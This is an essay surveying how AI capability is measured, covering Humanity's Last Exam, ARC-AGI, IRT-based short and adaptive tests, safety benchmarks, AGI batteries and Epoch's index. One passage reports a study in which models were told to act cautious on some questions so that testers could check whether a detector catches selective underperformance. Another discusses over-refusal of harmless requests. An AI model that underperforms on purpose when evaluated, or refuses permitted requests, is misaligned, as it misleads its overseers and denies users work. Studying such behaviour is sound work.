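Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) combines a failure filter with some rewriting. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describes the procedure. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions with short answers that a grader can check. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. HLE's makers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

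Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models tried it. The models had to fail any question that called for an exact answer. On multiple-choice questions, which had five or more options, they had to do worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the benchmark's makers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of options.

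The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve these, and 6,000 remained after this review. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the 2,500 public questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The makers also keep a private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

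GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. Even a model on the filtering panel can score above zero, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose each of four panel models has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. The chance that all four fail it during filtering is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so many such questions get through, and each model will answer about a tenth of them correctly on a later run. The makers therefore warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

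Humanity's Last Exam asked each model how confident it was in its answers and found most models badly overconfident. Some of this probably comes from filtering out questions that models answered correctly. A model that is right on exactly 90% of the questions where it gives its confidence as 90% is perfectly calibrated. But if the filter keeps only the questions it missed, the model will be wrong on every remaining question despite its 90% confidence. Models released after the exam had no part in the filter, so their results are better evidence of overconfidence. GPT-5, for example, had a calibration error of 50% (0% would be perfect), against 89% for GPT-4o.

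The exam's makers claim less for it than its name suggests. They write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also expected scores to rise quickly. Their preprint introducing the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, says models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models gained 30 percentage points on the exam in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard with 61.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. These scores leave room for improvement, but Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* already includes a successor, HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning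 and half on knowledge.

### Chollet's argument about intelligence

Most people would fail HLE too, because they have never studied subjects like hummingbird anatomy, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, based his definition of intelligence on this distinction between what someone knows and how well they learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system that skill by programming in knowledge of the task or training it on a vast number of examples. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but be unable to learn draughts.

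Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In much simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of (value of the skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is high when the task differs greatly from anything in that experience. Suppose systems X and Y start with one unit of relevant knowledge each and reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar game, but X needs one unit of experience and Y needs 19. All else being equal, X's ratio is 1/2 and Y's is 1/20, so X is ten times as intelligent by this measure.

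Nobody can calculate the full measure for a real system, since Chollet defines its terms by the length of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on ideas people grasp in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. This is meant to limit differences in prior knowledge between people and machines. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so neither people nor machines get much experience with it. If people still do much better, Chollet attributes the difference to more efficient learning.

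ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a single kind of new task that people pick up quickly and machines do not is enough to show that AGI is missing. The foundation made this argument in April 2026 in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, where it offered its record of how 458 people had done on the newest puzzles as proof that "we do not yet have AGI".

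The foundation builds each version to find whatever gap remains as models improve. ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles than the original. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tests of generalizing from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small interactive environments without instructions, where the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize also counts the player's actions. Each action adds to the player's experience of the environment, so counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition.

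### What closing the gap would show

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, and some prominent people had declared that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying so after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

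Chollet's argument does not support that conclusion. He argues that a system with general intelligence would learn new tasks about as efficiently as people do, so a system that cannot do this lacks general intelligence. A system that succeeds on one family of tasks has met one requirement but may still fail others. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It repeated the point after Astra's results, noting that the environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It still counted the results as meaningful progress towards generalization.

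Chollet proposed a more demanding criterion when he announced the results of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single score can show that this criterion has been met, but a long, unsuccessful search for such tasks would be evidence that it has. If designers tried 50 kinds of task, drawn at random from everything that people learn easily, and found none that were hard for AI, up to about 6% of such kinds could still be hard for it (at 95% confidence). In practice, designers look where they expect AI to be weak, so an unsuccessful search would be stronger evidence than this figure suggests, provided they tried many different kinds of task.

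A closed gap is also ambiguous, for the reason that led Chollet to his definition. Developers know the format of ARC-AGI-3 and can train models on thousands of similar games. A model that then succeeds may have learned each environment efficiently, or it may have already had a lot of relevant practice. The number of actions it takes inside an environment does not show which is true, because the practice happened earlier. An outsider would need to know what was in the training data to apply Chollet's definition, and leading developers rarely disclose that.

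An open gap can also mislead, because its size can depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness as well.

Anyone who accepts the argument now has to look for gaps elsewhere. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI systems had so far improved little, if at all, by repeatedly playing a long, strategic board game. That looks like the kind of weakness Chollet has in mind, but Epoch AI gave no figures for how quickly people improve at the game, and its report came out before GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Ordinary people do not find these tasks easy, so failing them would not show that machines lack an ability every person has.

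## The view that a small, well-chosen set of questions is enough

Researchers who work on benchmark compression cut most of the questions from existing benchmarks, because writing harder questions is slow and doesn't make those benchmarks any cheaper to run. They use earlier models' recorded answers to choose which questions to keep, and give new models only those. They think a hundred questions or fewer can often reproduce a model's score or ranking on the whole benchmark.

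Using fewer questions can save a lot of computing time and money. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues noted in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) that running one model on HELM, a broad collection of language tasks, takes more than 4,000 hours of computing on graphics chips or over $10,000 in fees. A developer who tests dozens of checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training) has to repeat this for each one. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how to reduce the computing and money that testing requires.

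### Redundant questions

A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect the ranking. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for 12 models on a 406-question benchmark about Indian financial regulation. All 12 models answered 143 of the questions correctly, and none answered another 5 correctly, so 36.5% of the benchmark doesn't separate any pair of models, meaning that one gets the question right and the other gets it wrong. A question that k models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs, which is 36 pairs when the models split evenly but only 11 when a single model fails. One third of the questions account for 69% of the separations.

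Other questions are redundant because they resemble each other. A model that does well in college chemistry usually does well in high-school chemistry. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) collected the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that two weighted combinations of the subjects explain 90% of the variance. Smola proposes running a new model on a few benchmarks and predicting its other scores. In tests on models that played no part in the selection, the most useful benchmarks were those that resemble many others. Selecting the benchmark that the already chosen ones predict worst can add an outlier that doesn't help predict the rest.

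### Choosing questions by their statistics

The oldest of the common methods needs only arithmetic. CSU East Bay's *Discriminative Item Analysis*, a guide for university instructors, sorts students by total score and compares the top 27% with the bottom 27%. With models in place of students, the discrimination index of an item is

D = pass rate of the top 27% of models − pass rate of the bottom 27%

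Suppose 100 models have taken a benchmark, so each group has 27 models. If 24 of the top group and 6 of the bottom group answer an item correctly, D is 0.89 − 0.22 = 0.67, and the item is worth keeping. If 27 and 26 answer correctly, D is 0.04, and the item barely separates the groups. If 8 and 14 answer correctly, D is −0.22, and someone should check the answer key. *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table* (Fan, 1952) provides a table for converting the two pass rates into measures of difficulty and discrimination.

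The index depends heavily on who took the test. Agustin Tristan Lopez, of the Mexican testing organisation CENEVAL, points out that the expected index is low when the test takers are all of similar ability, or when the test is much too hard or easy for them. So the values describe the sample rather than the items. An item with D = 0.67 among 100 models of mixed ability could have an index near zero among the ten best.

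IRT separates the two by estimating how useful an item is at each level of ability. The measure is Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

I = a²P(1 − P)

Here a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50% and close to zero when P is near 0% or 100%, so a tester learns little from an answer that was nearly certain in advance. Because a is squared, an item with twice the discrimination is four times as informative when P is 50%.

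Take item 1 with a = 1 and difficulty b = 1, and item 2 with a = 2 and b = 2.

| Model's ability | Item 1: chance correct | Item 1: information | Item 2: chance correct | Item 2: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 12% | 0.42 |
| θ = 0 | 27% | 0.20 | 2% | 0.07 |

A tester would choose item 2 for the model with an ability of 1, even though item 1 matches that model's ability exactly. The tester would choose item 1 for the weaker model. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.5 requires a total of 4. Reaching that total takes 10 items like item 2 or 16 like item 1 for the stronger model, and 57 like item 2 or 21 like item 1 for the weaker one.

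### tinyBenchmarks

A fixed subset has to work for models of many abilities. Benchmark designers can keep the questions with the most total information across earlier models, or they can group similar questions and take one from each group. *tinyBenchmarks* groups them. It fits an IRT model with several dimensions of ability to the earlier models' answers and uses it to describe each question by its difficulty and the abilities it requires. It then sorts the questions into, say, 100 clusters and picks the most central question of each as an "anchor". An anchor that represents 280 of MMLU's 14,000 questions counts for 2% of the score. Finally, it estimates the new model's ability from its answers, predicts its performance on the remaining questions, and combines this prediction with the weighted score.

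Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. They used three quarters of the models to choose the questions and fit the statistics, and tested the method on the rest. In one version the held-out models were chosen at random, and in another they were the newest, which is closer to how people would use the method. With 100 questions, the best methods estimated the held-out models' MMLU scores to within about 2 percentage points on average. In the random split, the error stayed below about 4 points for every model except one very weak one. The method was also fairly accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance. Anchors chosen from raw patterns of right and wrong answers gave noticeably worse estimates for these models.

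Clever selection accounts for only a small part of the 140-fold reduction from 14,000 questions to 100. By the standard-error formula, 100 questions drawn at random would miss a true score of 70% by about 3.7 points on average, and it would take about 330 random questions to bring this down to 2 points. Selection therefore reduces the number of questions needed roughly threefold. The rest of the reduction comes from accepting an error of 2 points, which is too large for comparing two close competitors.

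The 100 questions also work only because they are based on a much larger data set. A related project, metabench, used the records of more than 5,000 models, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). A team that has written 40 questions and tried them on five models has no score on a larger benchmark to estimate and hardly any data for choosing among its questions.

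### Adaptive tests

The best question depends on the model's ability, so a test can do better by choosing each question based on the answers so far. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for medical questions. The software selects the first question at random, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and then selects the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a set number of questions or the standard error is small enough.

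Suppose every item in a large bank has a = 1.5, and the software starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It first asks an item with difficulty 0. The model answers correctly, and its estimated ability rises to 0.49. The next item has a difficulty of 0.5, and another correct answer raises the estimate to 0.87. The model then fails an item with difficulty 0.9, and the estimate falls to 0.58. Each answer moves the estimate less as the evidence builds up, and the software asks few questions that are far too easy or too hard.

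In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models in training. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving out the six models they planned to test and their close relatives. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints of each of the six. To measure validity, they compared a checkpoint's ranks on two benchmarks that target the same ability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The table gives the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

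| Items per benchmark | Random items, percentage score | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 10 items, more than half of the improvement comes from scoring by IRT ability estimate instead of percentage, and the rest comes from choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, the three methods perform similarly. Adaptive choice matters more for keeping results steady from one checkpoint to the next. With 100 items, Hofmann and colleagues' measure of fluctuation is 19.8 for random items scored by percentage, 17.8 with IRT scoring and 6.1 with Fluid Benchmarking. Results from the fixed questions of *tinyBenchmarks* fluctuate more than those from random items, at 30.5.

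The method also avoids mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while Fluid Benchmarking's sets contained 0.01. Mislabelled questions often have low discrimination, so the method seldom picks them.

Hofmann and colleagues' check covers only convergent validity, and because both tests in each pair are multiple-choice, some of the agreement may come from the shared format. Ling and colleagues note that the adaptive method takes longer because it asks questions in sequence rather than all at once, and that giving each model different questions makes results harder to reproduce and to compare directly.

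### Short tests of safety

Two groups extended these methods in 2026 to safety benchmarks, which mostly check whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used results from 29 to 82 models on each of six benchmarks. They set aside 10 models at random, estimated the item statistics from the others, and checked how closely a short test's ranking of the 10 matched the full benchmark's. They repeated this with 70 to 100 different splits. The table shows the shortest adaptive test they tried that reached an average rank correlation of 0.90, or the longest test they tried if none did.

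| Benchmark | Full size | Items used | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive method uses six questions in place of 5,694, but 38 random questions already reach 0.93, so random sampling achieves most of the reduction. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method fails, while about 556 random questions are enough to reach 0.90. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination. This explains the result on AIR-Bench but not on SafetyBench, whose items vary just as much.

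A short test can also reach a rank correlation of 0.90 while putting many models in the wrong order. If it swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through all 10 models, the correlation would still be 0.94.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. In each of 20 random splits, they chose questions using 75% of the models and tested them on the other 25%. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptive questions estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and ranked the held-out models with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrank quickly as the number of questions grew, and with 50 questions, random selection estimated scores at least as accurately on five of the eight benchmarks.

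Both sets of results support careful selection mainly when a tester can use only ten or twenty questions, for example because people have to grade the answers. With a few hundred questions, a random sample is often about as good and requires no records of earlier models.

### Assumptions behind the short tests

The statistics for each question come from old models, and the method works only if new models behave similarly. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, and for models much more capable than those used to choose the questions. Hofmann and colleagues explain that adaptive tests have trouble with a big jump in ability. If none of the earlier models solved 200 of the questions, the statistics give all 200 the same maximum difficulty. The test soon gives a much better model these questions, but the statistics don't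 show which of them are harder. Both groups recommend updating the statistics regularly with newer models. Ling and colleagues report that random sampling can remain competitive when models change a lot.

This is a problem for benchmarks built from failures, since their makers begin with a few models that score near zero. It is also a problem for new benchmarks in general. In *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), when the *tinyBenchmarks* method had only ten earlier models to work from, it sometimes ranked models no better than random questions did.

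Testers can partly check whether a model answers as the statistics predict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. A model that is cautious only on some questions passes hard items while failing easier ones, which is unlikely at any single level of ability. A test for such patterns flagged at least 90% of these cases, but also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. It flagged only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary models with a higher score.

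Fluid Benchmarking also assumes that one number describes a model's ability on each benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several dimensions, so the assumption can be a useful simplification, but it affects which questions are selected. Suppose that in Plan-40, the invented planning test, skill with deadlines had little to do with the other planning skills. The eight deadline items would then show low discrimination, and a method that selects for high information would drop them. The short test might still rank most models correctly while no longer covering part of what the benchmark was supposed to measure. Clustering reduces this risk by taking a question from every group, and *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) evaluates an adaptive method that tracks several abilities at once.

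A single number clearly fails to summarize the eight safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one dimension explains 47% of the variance in models' abilities across them, and three explain 77%. One of the eight, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse often do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so the two partly cancel out in an average. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing raised a model's score on all the refusal benchmarks, the rank correlation obtained using 25 random questions rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of their methods for selecting questions improved it as much. The new average is easier to estimate, but it would be a poor measure of how well a model behaves because it rewards refusing harmless requests.

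A short test that reproduces the full score is only as valid as the full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their own tests recover the benchmark results but don't show that those results predict safety in actual use. If a model has memorised many of MMLU's questions, an accurate 100-question version will reproduce the model's inflated score. Fluid Benchmarking is a partial exception because it avoids most mislabelled questions. When its ranking differs from the full benchmark's, its ranking may be the better one, but only evidence from outside the benchmark could show which is better.

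## The view that general ability needs a broad battery of tests

A hundred well-chosen questions can stand in for a large benchmark, but they measure only what that benchmark measures. Claims about general intelligence cover many abilities, including reasoning, memory, perception and learning, so some researchers want a battery of many different tests, with the results reported together. Some start with a list of abilities from psychology and look for tests of each. Others use a statistical model to combine scores from existing benchmarks.

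Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued for varied tests after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes him as saying that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He said the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. This is compatible with Chollet's argument that a single failure can rule AGI out but a single success can't establish it.

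### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped the design of most major intelligence tests since the late 1990s. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from one version of the theory.

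Hendrycks and colleagues leave out abilities that need a body, such as smell and touch, and group the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each, with a total of 100 counting as AGI.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, essays, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
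| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | remembering a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognising and creating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, judging rhythm | 0 | 6 |
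| Speed | reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning consist of 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), 1 out of 1 for planning and 0 out of 1 for adaptation. Most of these scores depend on a pass mark. A model earns the deduction points with 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions, provided it also passes checks for memorisation. The planning point requires at least 90% on each of two planning benchmarks.

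The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test taker completes a pattern. There are two versions, one with the puzzles described in words and one with them drawn. In each version, a model gets no points below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point from the 50th and 2 points from the 90th. A model at the 51st percentile therefore earns the same as one at the 89th, and nine out of ten people would miss full marks.

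Other pass marks are demanding too, such as solving competition-level problems in algebra and geometry. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total of 100 represents mastery of everything tested, and that a college degree is not enough to reach it. But they give no total for any person. A typical graduate might score well below 100, so we can't tell from GPT-5's score of 57 how far it was from matching one.

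### How many questions stand behind a score

The battery is a list of tasks with examples, and it names a dataset only where a suitable one exists. For mathematics, a tester can use GSM8K and MATH, which have plenty of questions, but long-term memory storage has no dataset. Its 10 points are based on 22 illustrative examples covering nine skills, two of which have a single example each. In one of these two examples, the AI reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

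Hendrycks and colleagues consider this open format a strength because testers can use the best material available at the time and developers can't train a model on a fixed set of answers. They also warn that a model that passes all the examples may still lack the ability. The drawback is that two people can grade the same model differently, and the published totals have no margins of error.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 one-point skills, depending on which questions the tester happens to write. If the results are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2 points and a margin of about ±4 points. The zeros for memory storage are less sensitive to the choice of questions, because a model that keeps nothing from one session to the next will fail the story test however many stories the tester tries.

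### How the weights change the total

The choice of weights can change the total much more. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Suppose one tester cares mostly about academic ability and gives 20% to each of the first four domains and 20% to the other six combined. GPT-5 scores 90%, 100%, 100% and 70% in the first four, which contribute 0.2 × 360 = 72 points. The other six add 7, for a total of 79. A second tester gives 20% to each of the three memory domains and divides the remaining 40% among the other seven.

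| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27 | 57 |
| Academic | 39 | 79 |
| Memory | 24 | 44 |

GPT-5 is either four fifths of the way to AGI or less than half, depending on how the domains are weighted. It ranks ahead of GPT-4 under any weights because it does at least as well in every domain. But two models with different strengths could easily swap ranks if the weights changed.

The way abilities are divided into domains also affects how much each one counts toward the total. The version of the theory with 16 broad abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, averaging the two scores and weighting the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5's total would be 61.

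*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from the same theory and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A perfect reasoner without a body would get 50% on that measure, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues don't count motor skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory constrains people who make claims about AGI, since they can't rewrite its list of abilities. They still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and how to combine the results.

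Averaging domain scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores zero on memory storage but perfectly on everything else. Its total would be 90 despite a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten domain scores with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalize low scores to different degrees, then averages the results. For GPT-5, the domain scores he uses add up to 58, but his measure gives 24%.

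The geometric mean, one member of the family, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. If he had counted the zero as 1%, the result would have been about 39%. His point about bottlenecks is reasonable, but his result depends heavily on the difference between a memory score of 0.0001% and one of 1%, which nobody can detect.

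Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because that score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, and an easier set would have produced a score closer to 58%.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Google DeepMind framework that gives no total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

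The evaluation has three stages. Researchers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks to people under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, which is a lower standard than the well-educated adult Hendrycks and colleagues use. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty and present the ten percentages as a profile.

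Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half of the people in all ten at once. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 among people and scores followed bell curves, only 1 person in 11 would be below the median in all ten. A system just above every median would beat only those people in every faculty, and everyone else would match or beat it in at least one.

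The highest profile they describe is the 99th percentile in every faculty, and establishing that percentile takes a large sample of people. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the top 1%, and a sample of about 300 lowers that chance to 5%.

The two batteries also have different rules on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off outside tools and start a new session for their memory tests, because they think very long prompts and searches can hide a lack of memory. Burnell and colleagues test the system as people use it, including its built-in tools, and care about what it remembers rather than how. An assistant that saves notes to a file and reads them the next day could do well in the second battery but score zero for memory storage in the first. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tools can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date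 shows only that it can search. They recommend giving human test-takers the same tools.

Few of the necessary tests existed when the framework came out. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Entrants had a month to build benchmarks for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) and could try them on leading models. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entrant's benchmark for the executive functions track. The competition produced candidate tasks for the first stage, but a representative sample of people must still take them before anyone can draw a profile.

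### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from scores that models already have. Its *Overview* of the index lists 41 benchmarks, but most models have been tested on only some of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average would favour models tested on the easier benchmarks.

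The index solves this with item response theory, treating a whole benchmark as if it were a single item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is the two-parameter formula for single items, where the ability is the model's capability C (its ECI), the difficulty is the benchmark's difficulty D, and the discrimination is the benchmark's slope α.

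Suppose three benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. An older model with an ECI of 130 scores 73% on benchmark 1 and 27% on benchmark 2. By the equation, it is 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the second's, so the difficulties are 120 and 140. A newer model scores 73% on benchmark 2 and 50% on benchmark 3. Its ECI is therefore 150, and so is the difficulty of benchmark 3. A third model takes only benchmark 3 and scores 27%, which puts its ECI at 140. The third model is 10 points ahead of the older model, although the two have no benchmark in common.

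An error in one model's score can affect other models' scores through the same chain. If the newer model had seen some of benchmark 2's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 62%, its ECI should be 145 and the third model's 135. The leak has therefore raised the third model's ECI too, even though that model never took benchmark 2. In practice many more models link the benchmarks, so one bad score has less effect, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, and that kind of error would not average out.

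The index is fairly stable when the benchmarks change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares it with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict a measure outside its own data, models' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). The index explained 85% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

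ECI scores are hard to interpret. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and says that a score means nothing by itself. The scale has no maximum and no human score, so it cannot show whether a model has reached AGI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off of combining many benchmarks, whereas a time horizon is expressed in minutes or hours. To make the index more concrete, Epoch AI converts it into expected benchmark scores. A rise from 140 to 150 corresponds to a rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, even though the two benchmarks are equally difficult on Epoch AI's scale.

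Distances on the scale are also less certain than the order of the models. Epoch AI says that a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions, and that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 likewise may not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100.

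Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture what a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their equation predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index from the benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics, to show how much the choice of benchmarks matters.

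The selection depends on which benchmarks exist. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts them into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, is not one of these groups, so a model could lead the index and still have the amnesia that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

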